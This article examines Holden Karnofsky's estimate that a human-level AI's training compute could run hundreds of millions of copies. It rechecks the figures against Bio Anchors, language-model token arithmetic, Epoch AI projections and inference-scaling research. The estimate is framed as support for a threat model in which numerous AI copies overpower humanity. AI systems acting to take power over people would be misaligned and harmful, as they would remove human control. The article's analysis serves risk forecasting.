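# Karnofsky's estimate that the compute used to train a human-level AI could run hundreds of millions of copies

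## The claim, the division behind it and the figures chosen

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that several hundred million human-level AIs could be at work soon after the first one existed. He made the estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He reasoned that creating such a system would take an enormous amount of computation, far more than running one copy of it. Whoever had the computers to create the system could therefore use them to run that many copies for about a year.

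The AI systems in question are neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers find these numbers by training the network rather than writing them by hand. The program attempts a task, such as telling a photo of a dog from one of a cat, a correction shifts the parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats millions of times or more. Karnofsky's earlier post *Forecasting transformative AI* calls this "a massive amount of trial-and-error". Training is expensive, but it happens once. Afterwards the developers can copy the finished parameters onto any suitable machine and run the model, which means giving it new inputs and collecting its outputs. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop but which costs him very little to run on his own computer.

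Engineers measure both training compute and running compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to create a model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the total for GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). Running compute is a rate, the FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that one copy uses while it works at human speed. Karnofsky divided a training total by a running rate to get his estimate.

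Karnofsky uses the number to argue that AI could overpower humanity if it ever had that aim. He imagines AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more, and argues that sheer numbers would be enough. The familiar version of the argument relies on a machine far cleverer than any person, with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers". Karnofsky's version depends heavily on the number of copies, because a few thousand human-level AIs would amount to a mid-sized company, while several hundred million would be a bigger workforce than any country has except China and India.

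Karnofsky writes that there would be over 1000 times as many copies as employees at Intel or Google, and over 100 times as many as active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies would equal something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion (65% of 7.9 billion people). He expects this initial population to earn money and rent more hardware, which could increase it to billions.

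### The division

All the arithmetic is in a footnote. Karnofsky assumes that a human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Then:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds

The FLOP cancel, leaving the length of time one copy could run on the computation used for training. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 10^16 seconds is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The same computation could instead run about 317 million copies for one year. A convenient unit for this is the copy-year, which is one copy running continuously for one year.

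The division gives the number of copy-years, but the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the hardware works. If the 10^30 FLOP training run lasts a year, the machines must perform about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and at 10^14 FLOP/s per copy they can host 317 million copies. If training takes only 100 days, the machines must be 3.65 times as fast, at about 1.16 × 10^23 FLOP/s, and can host about 1.16 billion copies. Running those copies for 100 days would use as much computation as the training did, so the total is still 317 million copy-years. The number of copies running at once would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population in the first case and about 23% in the second.

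A shorter training run means more copies at once. The figure of "several hundred million copies for about a year" follows if training also took about a year, a duration that Karnofsky never states. After that year, the copies will have used as much computation as training did, but a developer who owns the machines can keep running them for as long as the machines last and the electricity is paid for.

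Karnofsky acknowledges two simplifications. He assumes a single system from one massive training run, though developers might well build several systems in stages. They might also prefer fewer copies of a bigger model or more copies of a smaller one. He claims that the total output would match that of several hundred million roughly human-level workers, whatever the number of programs.

### Where the training figure comes from

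Both inputs come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a long draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to forecast when someone would build transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Nobody knows how much computation such a system would need, so she looked for quantities in nature that might serve as a guide: the computation a human brain performs, the computation of a whole childhood, the information in the genome, and the computation of all animal brains over evolution. From these she built six hypotheses about training compute and gave each a probability. She separately estimated when anyone could afford that much. Karnofsky summarizes the result as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

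This method is loose, as Karnofsky acknowledges. In his post on the copies, he calls the report a "bounding exercise". In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with critics about most of the weaknesses they have pointed out to him, but still defends the method.

For the copy estimate, Karnofsky supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, which he describes as "on the soonish side", and picks inputs to match. That date has since become fairly ordinary. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, as Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute note in comparing her inputs with other forecasters'. By 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the discussion was about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

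Karnofsky justifies 10^30 FLOP by saying that it is about ten times the report's central figure for the compute available in 2036, and about the 30th percentile of the compute needed under the report's "short horizon" hypothesis. These two justifications are not equally strong.

The supply claim is roughly right. Cotra's central inputs for 2025 are 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and $1 billion for the most expensive training run. From then on, the price of computation halves and spending doubles every 2.5 years. Over eleven years, FLOP per dollar and spending each grow about 21-fold, which gives about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 2036. Karnofsky's 10^30 is five or six times as much, but this hardly matters because the uncertainties in Cotra's report span many factors of ten. The same central path reaches 10^30 only about three years later, in 2039.

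Training takes more compute when feedback comes slowly. A model that guesses the next word of a text gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait months. Cotra captures this with the effective horizon, which is how much experience a model needs, on average, to get one useful learning signal. She measures experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. Her short-horizon hypothesis covers horizons from 1 to 1000 subjective seconds, with a median of about 32. The medium range runs up to about 1.7 weeks and the long range up to about 32 years.

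For the short horizon, Cotra puts the median training requirement at about 10^31 FLOP. Her distribution spans many orders of magnitude, so a 30th percentile somewhere near 10^30 is plausible. But the distribution is for 2020 algorithms, as she says repeatedly, and she adds that requirements will fall in later years as algorithms improve. Karnofsky does not mention this in his footnote.

The correction is large because, in Cotra's forecast, the requirement halves every two to three and a half years, up to a cap that varies with the hypothesis. Sixteen years at the slower pace would divide it by more than 20. Even if a cap stopped the improvement at a factor of ten, the short-horizon median for 2036 would fall to 10^30, which is Karnofsky's number. So under this hypothesis, a 10^30 FLOP run in 2036 would have a better chance of success than "30th percentile" suggests.

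Better algorithms, though, reduce the number of copies if they lower the compute needed for training but not for running the model. If developers in 2036 need only 10^29 FLOP for training, and running the model takes as much as before, the training compute would be enough for 32 million copy-years instead of 317 million.

### The running cost is a hundredth of the report's central figure

Karnofsky describes his other input, 10^14 FLOP/s, as about a tenth of the Bio Anchors central estimate, but it is about a hundredth. Cotra begins Part 3 of the report by restating her conclusion from Part 1, a distribution for the compute needed to run a transformative model, centred at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. For a model that works at human speed, this is the same as FLOP/s. She adds that this is ten times her central estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s.

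The brain figure draws on Joe Carlsmith's investigation for Open Philanthropy, in which he consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. Cotra added the extra factor of ten because artificial networks may be less efficient than brains. Karnofsky knew about this factor, since his earlier summary of Cotra's report says that a transformative model "would need to be about 10x the size of a human brain". When he wrote the footnote, he most likely had the brain's 10^15 in mind as the central estimate, since 10^14 is a tenth of that.

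He also says, correctly, that 10^14 is "well within" the report's error bars. Cotra assumed an uncertainty of about a factor of 1,000 in each direction when she estimated how much bigger or smaller than the brain a transformative model would be. The 10^14 figure is a factor of 100 below her central estimate, which is low but within that range.

The choice matters because copy-years vary in inverse proportion to running cost. With training compute fixed at 10^30 FLOP:

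| Running cost of one copy | Where the figure comes from | Copy-years | Share of the world's working-age people, if run for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | Karnofsky's assumption | 317 million | 6% |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Cotra's central estimate for the human brain | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model | 3.2 million | 0.06% |

At 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, the copies would still outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than ten to one and would roughly match the US armed forces, including reserves. They would form a formidable organisation but would not rival humanity in number, at least until they acquired much more hardware.

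There is a decent defence of the low figure, even if "a tenth" is a slip, because the two inputs are not independent. In the neural-network hypotheses, a bigger model needs more compute per second of training and also more seconds of training, so Cotra reckons that each tenfold increase in the compute needed to run a model raises its training compute about a hundredfold. If human-level AI arrives early, one likely reason is that a small model turned out to be good enough, so anyone who assumes an early arrival should expect the compute needed to run it to be below the centre of the distribution. Karnofsky says something close to this when he describes his inputs as "consistent with transformative AI being developed on the soon side". The argument supports a figure lower than 10^16, but not 10^14 in particular.

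It also weakens the case for pairing 10^14 with 10^30. By Cotra's rule, a model that needs a hundredth of the central estimate of compute to run needs about a ten-thousandth of the compute to train. The short-horizon median then drops from 10^31 to about 10^27 FLOP, and dividing that by 10^14 gives only about 317,000 copy-years. The 30th percentile that Karnofsky quotes is an average over models of every size, most of which need far more compute to run than his.

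For a 10^14 FLOP/s model to need 10^30 FLOP of training, something else must raise its training compute about a thousandfold. A longer horizon would do this, because training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. Multiplying 32 subjective seconds by a thousand gives just under nine hours, the middle of Cotra's medium range. Karnofsky's two numbers therefore fit together in Bio Anchors if they describe a small model that learns from slow feedback, but not under the short-horizon hypothesis he cites for the training figure.

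### Whether central assumptions would raise the figure

Karnofsky presents his estimate as cautious, saying that the report's central assumptions would give a higher number of copies. Since the central figure for running compute is 10^16 FLOP/s, this can be true only if training compute exceeds 10^32 FLOP. At exactly 10^32, the result is again 317 million copy-years.

Four of the six hypotheses in Bio Anchors use the 10^16 figure, so the division works for each of them directly. The training requirements are Cotra's medians for 2020 algorithms:

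| Hypothesis | Cotra's probability | Median training compute | Copy-years at 10^16 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 FLOP | 32 million |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 9.5 billion |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 95 billion |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 FLOP | 317 trillion |

(The two hypotheses missing here, which start from the computation of a human lifetime and of evolution, fix no model size. Cotra gives them 5% and 10%, and leaves the last 10% for the possibility that training takes more computation than any of the six predicts.)

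Karnofsky justifies his training figure with the short-horizon hypothesis, under which central assumptions cut his estimate to a tenth. Under the other three hypotheses, central assumptions raise it by a factor of at least 30. Cotra gives those three more combined weight than the short horizon and considers the medium horizon the most likely case, so his remark is right about the report as a whole.

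The huge numbers in the lower rows still deserve some suspicion, because they depend on somebody training a model with 2020 algorithms at a cost nobody could have met in 2020. In Cotra's forecast, transformative AI arrives when computing requirements have fallen and budgets have risen enough for a developer to afford the training run, which limits how much computation that run can use.

A more realistic central case uses figures for 2050. That year is near the middle of the forecast, since Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the best-guess version of Cotra's model gives about a 46% chance that the necessary compute is attainable by then. On the central price trend, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^20 FLOP in 2050. Cotra caps spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the leading economy, which at 3% growth would be around $500 billion that year. That would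 buy about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, enough to run roughly 630 million copies for a year at 10^16 FLOP/s each.

Karnofsky's remark therefore holds, but by a factor of about two instead of hundreds or thousands, and for a date 14 years later than the one he chose. In 2036, the central path makes 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP available, enough for about 560,000 copy-years at the central estimate of the compute needed to run a copy.

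## Why the ratio measures how much experience training takes

Karnofsky's division gives how long one copy could run on the compute used for training. In Bio Anchors, this is also how long the model spent learning, because Cotra calculates training compute by multiplying the compute needed to run the model for one second by the number of seconds of experience it needs. Dividing training compute by the compute needed per second therefore gives the number of seconds of experience.

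For the hypotheses based on neural networks, her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP needed to run the model for one subjective second. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. K·P^α is the total number of samples, or useful learning signals, that the model needs. It grows with P, the number of parameters. Cotra estimated the constants K and α from theory and from evidence on how much data networks of different sizes need.

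Each sample takes H subjective seconds, so training on K·P^α samples gives the model H × K·P^α subjective seconds of experience. Under Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, the median training compute is 10^31 FLOP. Dividing that by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gives 10^15 subjective seconds, or 32 million years. At 32 subjective seconds per sample, that is about 3 × 10^13 samples.

Karnofsky's inputs imply that the model learns from 10^16 subjective seconds, or 317 million years, of experience, which is why he gets 317 million copy-years. The results for longer horizons are larger for the same reason. Under the long-horizon hypothesis, 317 trillion copy-years means 317 trillion years of experience, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

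A single copy would take too long to get through all this experience, so developers feed the network many pieces of data at once, which amounts to running many copies side by side. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, points this out in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). To get through 317 million years of experience in one year, the machines must already do the work of 317 million copies running at human speed. When training ends, the developer can use those machines for other work.

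### A learner as efficient as a person

Suppose a model learned as efficiently as a person does and became as competent as an adult after 30 years of experience. Training it would take as much compute as running one copy for 30 years, so the same compute could run about 30 copies for a year. Doubling the compute needed to run a copy wouldn't change that number, because it would double the training compute too.

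Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies therefore depends on the model needing about ten million times as much experience as a person. Slow learning creates most of the gap between the compute needed to train a neural network and the compute needed to run it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes this gap sound ordinary for software by comparing it with Windows, but Microsoft's development costs have nothing to do with learning.

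Existing networks learn slowly by human standards, and researchers disagree about the reason. Evolution may have given infants a head start that a network with random initial parameters lacks. Another popular idea is that people learn faster because they have bodies. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on gwern.net, questions this idea because training on data from robots has not made models better at other tasks.

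If someone found an algorithm that learns as well as a person, there might still be a great many copies. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for running one copy, 30 years of experience takes about 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. A training run that small would use a tiny part of the world's computers. Finnveden notes that the developer could then run many more copies by getting more hardware. The ratio would be small and a poor guide to the eventual number of copies, which would depend on how many machines were available and who could pay for them.

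### The same rule for language models

Language models allow a more direct check, since developers sometimes publish how much training text they used. These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a typical network uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Training takes more computation per token than running the network because, after the network guesses, a second calculation works backwards through it to find how each parameter should change. This second calculation takes about twice as much computation as the guess, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

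For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, training takes 6PD FLOP and running takes 2P FLOP per token. Dividing the first by the second gives 3D, so the compute that trained the model could generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, regardless of the model's size.

(Cotra's formula has no separate factor for the backward calculation. With a factor of three added, Karnofsky's 317 million copy-years would correspond to 106 million years of experience, and the 30-year learner would pay for 90 copy-years. Neither change affects the argument much.)

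OpenAI's output in 2024 was close to what this rule gives. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, compares this with training sets on the order of 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives three times that, or 30 trillion, so OpenAI used about as much computation to run its models for a year as to train one.

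In a comment on Karnofsky's post, one reader who had been suspicious of the gap between training and running compute did nearly the same check and was largely persuaded. The reader's rule of thumb was that a developer who uses as much compute to run a model as to train it can generate as much text as the training set holds. This leaves out the factor of three, but the comment allowed for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction.

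In Bio Anchors, a more capable model needs more experience, so the ratio keeps growing. The reader disagreed with Karnofsky about this and expected developers to run short of text first, after reaching perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much language data as GPT-3 had used. More thorough crawls of the web might multiply the supply by 10, and private material such as emails and office documents might multiply it by another 10 to 100.

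Compute could grow much further than that. Developers would then train larger and larger models on about the same amount of text. Because model size cancels out of the ratio, the number of tokens a model could generate with its training compute would level off. The population of AIs would grow quickly for a few years and then stay about the same size while the AIs became more capable.

### Finnveden's formula

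Finnveden worked out how many tokens a second the training machines could generate once training is over:

tokens per second = 3mp / N

Here p is the number of parameters, m is the number of training tokens per parameter, and N is the length of training in seconds. Training uses mp tokens, and the machines could generate three times that many in the same time, or 3mp/N tokens per second. Finnveden takes m = 20 from DeepMind's 2022 research on a model called Chinchilla, which found that increasing parameters and data together makes the best use of training compute.

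In one of his examples, a model with 10^14 parameters trains for a year. The compute used to train it could run it for 3 × 20 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^15 tokens. Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is about 190 million tokens per second, which he rounds to 200 million. If one person's work corresponds to 10 tokens per second, an assumption the next section tests, this is about 19 million copies.

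Training the model in this example would take about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, which is close to Karnofsky's budget. Yet that compute would run only about a seventeenth as many copies, because a model of this size needs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s to produce 10 tokens per second, twenty times the compute Karnofsky assumed for running one copy.

A language model would match Karnofsky's result only if it were much smaller, and trained on much more data, than the Chinchilla proportions imply for the same training compute. At 10 tokens per second, 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to run a model with 5 trillion parameters. Spending 10^30 FLOP on training that model would require 33 quadrillion tokens, or about 6,700 per parameter instead of the Chinchilla ratio of 20. A model trained on 33 quadrillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio would be far larger and would take about 3 × 10^32 FLOP to train.

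Developers depart from those proportions. Customers pay for running a model over and over, so it often makes sense to train a smaller model on extra data until it performs as well as a larger one. This raises the number of copies because the training set grows and each copy needs less hardware. But a factor of more than 300 would be a large departure.

Finnveden also considers a longer horizon, for which the formula becomes 3mpH / N, where H is the number of tokens' worth of experience behind each learning signal. With a horizon of an hour and three months of training, his 10^14-parameter model could process on the order of a trillion tokens per second. As in Bio Anchors, slower feedback increases the compute needed to train the model but not the compute needed to run it.

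### From GPT-4 to the models of 2025

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had not published its size, so Davidson started from an outside estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for training and assumed that training took 115 days. That implies machines running at 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The Chinchilla proportions suggested 500 billion parameters, hence 10^12 FLOP per token:

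3 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP per token ÷ 10 tokens per second = 300,000 copies

These copies would all run at once on machines that had trained the model in under four months, so the training compute comes to about 95,000 copy-years. Davidson supposed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the previous model. Each step would multiply training compute by a hundred and the number of copies by ten, giving 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

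Published training sets have grown more slowly than that. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the figure for their leading models. The table converts several amounts of data into copy-years, counting 10 tokens per second as one copy.

| Training data | Tokens | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
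| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 2,900 |
| GPT-4, on Davidson's assumptions (2023) | 10 trillion | 95,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 143,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 342,000 |
| Low estimate of the data available by 2030 | 400 trillion | 3.8 million |
| High estimate of the data available by 2030 | 20 quadrillion | 190 million |
| Needed to match Karnofsky | 33 quadrillion | 317 million |

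Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives the two estimates for 2030. Even the higher one falls short of Karnofsky's figure, which would take about 2,200 times as much data as Llama 3 was trained on. Training data grew 120-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3, so developers have already reached the bottom of the range that Karnofsky's reader thought possible.

Language models have also needed far less experience than Karnofsky's inputs imply. At 10 tokens per second, a person would take in about 9.5 billion tokens in 30 years. Llama 3 was trained on about 1,600 times that, which is inefficient but far less than ten million times. If developers reach human level with methods similar to today's, the ratio could easily be in the hundreds of thousands or the millions.

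Karnofsky's own method, which divides by a fixed 10^14 FLOP/s, gives a similar answer for recent systems. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in 2025. Dividing that compute by 10^14 FLOP/s gives 5 × 10^12 seconds, or about 158,000 copy-years.

The match with Llama 3's 143,000 is partly luck. A model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens would have about 5.6 trillion parameters, and running it at 10 tokens per second would happen to take about 10^14 FLOP/s. For a model with 750 billion parameters and the same training data, the token method still gives 143,000 copy-years, but dividing the training compute by 10^14 FLOP/s gives only 21,000.

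A 10^30 FLOP training run would use 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10^30 FLOP in a little under five years, around 2030, six years earlier than Karnofsky supposed. Based on power supply and network capacity, Epoch AI also estimates that the largest possible run in 2030, spread over several sites, would use between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

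The number of copies would grow as fast as training compute only if running each copy still took 10^14 FLOP/s. If developers increased parameters and data together, fivefold annual growth in training compute would multiply the number of copy-years by only about 2.2 each year, and the compute used for a 10^30 FLOP training run would provide about 17 million copy-years.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

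The calculation so far assumes that a model learns from text people have already written. Karnofsky's reader allowed that developers might train a model on the same text many times, or have models generate new training data. The reader gave this only a 30% chance of making a big difference, but thought it more likely if the field returned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is scored on how well it did. Developers have since returned to it, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 among the early examples.

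Practice raises the ratio because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to write and 6 to learn from, and that total of 8 is enough to generate four tokens later, instead of three. The ratio rises further if the developer discards most attempts. Suppose the model writes ten solutions to a problem, an automatic checker accepts one, and the developer trains on only that one. Each token in the accepted solution has then required 26 FLOP per parameter, enough to generate 13 tokens later.

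Another reader objected that synthetic data cannot hold more information than the program that produced it. This is a fair worry about raw output, but checking the output helps to answer it. When a program tests whether code runs or a proof is valid, the result adds information that the model did not reliably have.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from GovAI, an AI policy research centre in Oxford, describes a related technique. The developer lets a model compute for longer on each task to get better answers, then trains a model on those answers. The extra computation counts as training compute. If the new model can give equally good answers without the long deliberation, it takes little compute to run for its ability, and the training compute could run more copies.

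Reinforcement learning also makes Cotra's effective horizon relevant again, since a model may spend an hour on a programming task and get a single score at the end. In principle, enough such practice could produce Karnofsky's ratio without a gigantic model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to produce 10 tokens per second, so 317 million copy-years would take only 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is within the range of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considers likely to be possible at a single site by 2030. This calculation leaves open whether a model that small would keep improving through so much practice and reach human level.

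## How much computation one human-equivalent needs

Estimating how many AI workers could run at once requires deciding how much computation does the work of one person. Karnofsky bases his figure on the human brain, while Davidson and Finnveden base their counts on words, at about 10 tokens per second for each person. Both measures are uncertain, and with either one, the answer depends heavily on how the computation needed to run a model grows with its size.

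### Brains and words

In his 2020 report on the brain, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". The condition matters because the first human-level AI may run on rather bad software and so need more computation.

Measuring human output in words is difficult because people read, write and think at different speeds. A typical person types about 52 words a minute, which is about 1.2 tokens per second at three-quarters of a word per token, and reads about 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens per second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumes in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a person's internal monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 per second. Davidson's figure is meant to cover writing, speaking and thinking together. He gives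 it both as 10 words per second and as 10 tokens per second, although 10 words would be about 13 tokens.

Ten tokens per second is a high estimate of how fast a person produces words. Over an eight-hour day it comes to about 216,000 words, while a typist who never paused would manage 25,000. Assuming a higher rate per person lowers the estimated number of copies, so in that sense the assumption is cautious. But people do a lot of their thinking without words, and an AI may need many more words than a person to finish the same job.

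The two measures agree only for a very large model. A language model with 50 trillion parameters uses 10^15 FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second, and one with 750 billion parameters uses about 1.5% as much at the same speed.

### One training run, four answers

Suppose somebody trains a human-level AI in 2030 with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the middle of Epoch AI's range for that year. If training takes 100 days, the machines must perform about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table gives the number of human-equivalents those machines could then run at once, under four assumptions about how much computation each one needs.

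| Assumption about running cost | At 13 tokens per second per person | At 1.2 tokens per second per person |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training compute | 8,000 | 90,000 |
| Equals Carlsmith's brain figure, 10^15 FLOP/s | 23 million | 23 million |
| Follows from GPT-4's speed on real chips, for a model 100 times as large | 20 million | 225 million |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 6 billion | 70 billion |

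The top row keeps GPT-3's ratio of training compute to running compute. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run, so its training compute could generate about 900 billion tokens. Keeping this ratio in 2030 would mean building a model with about 10^17 parameters and training it on no more text than GPT-3 had. Llama 3 was already trained on 50 times as much text, so this row is a lower bound that models in 2030 are unlikely to reach.

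The third row starts from hardware. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens per second on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI projects that a leading company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s in 2030. The 2030 training run uses about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. If parameters and data grow equally, the new model is 100 times as large, so each chip produces about 2.6 tokens per second and all 100 million together produce about 260 million tokens per second.

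Finnveden's formula gives about 280 million tokens per second for the same run. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations assume that parameters and data grow together. An H100 running GPT-4 reaches only about 15% of its theoretical maximum, largely because it waits for data from memory. If later chips reached 50%, the estimate in the third row would rise to between 65 million and 750 million.

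The bottom row uses Aschenbrenner's assumption that running costs stay flat as models improve. His first argument is that OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 in 2024 than it had for GPT-3 at release, although GPT-4 is a far better model. His second uses the Chinchilla proportions, under which a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. Aschenbrenner counts better algorithms as extra compute, and thinks they have supplied about half of the growth, measured in factors of ten. A 10,000-fold increase would then combine 100 times as much computation with algorithms 100 times as efficient. The model would be 100 times as large (the square root of 10,000), but if the better algorithms also cut the cost of running a model of a given size by a factor of 100, the two effects would cancel.

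Aschenbrenner concedes that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to running. His price comparison is also weak evidence about computation, because prices depend on profit margins and chip costs as well. The 2030 model's costs stay flat only if better algorithms cancel a roughly 100-fold increase in size. That may well happen over seven years, but this assumption accounts for most of the gap between the bottom two rows.

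The rest of the gap comes from scaling up a shaky estimate of ChatGPT's traffic in 2024 to get the 6 billion figure. The estimate was 26 million daily users, each sending 15 queries a day and getting 2,000 tokens back per query, or about 9 million tokens per second. Altman's figure for OpenAI's output that year, 100 billion words a day, is only about 1.5 million tokens per second. Scaling up from Altman's figure instead gives about 1 billion.

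If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, as Karnofsky assumes, about 230 million could run at once, which is at the high end of the third row. So his assumption is optimistic but not outlandish.

### If human-level work takes longer thinking

All the word-based estimates assume that an AI gets as much done per token as a person does. If it needs ten times as many tokens for the same work, the estimated number of human-equivalents falls to a tenth. This issue became pressing in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do much better on hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering.

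Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that fewer copies could run if developers reach human level by having a model compute longer on each task. If it computes 100 times longer, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and each task costs up to 100 times as much. The first human-level systems might therefore cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they had much effect. In the later version for GovAI, Ord adds that one could equally think of the systems as 100 times slower, since the amount of work done per day is the same.

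The 1% is a rough figure, because a larger model that needs no extra thinking also takes more compute to run. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in running compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training compute. A 100-fold increase in thinking is therefore equivalent to about 25 times as much training. Under the Chinchilla proportions, a model with 25 times the training compute has five times as many parameters, so it needs five times as much compute per token. On the same chips, the model that thinks for longer could handle a twentieth as many tasks as the larger one. But whoever trained the larger model would probably own far more chips, so their lead in human-equivalents could be much larger.

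In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for evidence of rising costs in data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR rates each task by the time it takes a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get the AI's cost per hour of human work. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near their limits, with GPT-5 at $120 an hour on two-hour tasks and o3 at $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true prices might be several times lower.

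A longer task takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point against Ord. AI labour is becoming less competitive only if its cost is rising relative to a human's, and Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came without such a rise.

METR's task-by-task records fit Redwood's view better. Successive leading models completed tasks close to their time horizons for roughly 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend. Ord's method gives higher figures because it uses the spending limit a model needs to reach a given horizon. That limit has to cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so dividing it by the horizon overstates the hourly cost. For GPT-5, his method implies a budget of more than $10 for a task of one to two hours, whereas the median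 successful attempt at such a task cost $1.29. Successful attempts are probably cheaper than failed ones, and the full cost includes the failures and checking the work, but it could be several times higher than 3% and still be well below the human cost.

### Ways around the handicap

According to GovAI, the gains from extra thinking often level off after a few factors of ten. A developer with a mediocre model therefore can't get human-level work by running it a million times longer, and may have to train a better model instead. This limits how large the handicap can get, although the limit has been rising. On one test, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without its gains levelling off.

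Developers can also move the cost from running a model to training it. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI describes the exchange with a simple formula:

output ∝ I × T^c

T is training compute, I is the compute used to run the model, and c is the number of factors of ten by which a developer can cut I by making T ten times larger. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Running compute can also replace training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that on certain science and maths tests, a model without step-by-step reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a similar model that reasons.

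This exchange has a large effect on Karnofsky's division because it changes both numbers at once. Suppose c is 1 and a developer could build a human-level AI with his inputs, 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for running. The developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the running compute, but the training compute would then be enough for 3.2 million copy-years instead of 317 million. With ten times the training compute and a tenth of the running compute, it would be enough for 32 billion. The same level of ability is therefore compatible with headcounts that differ by a factor of 10,000.

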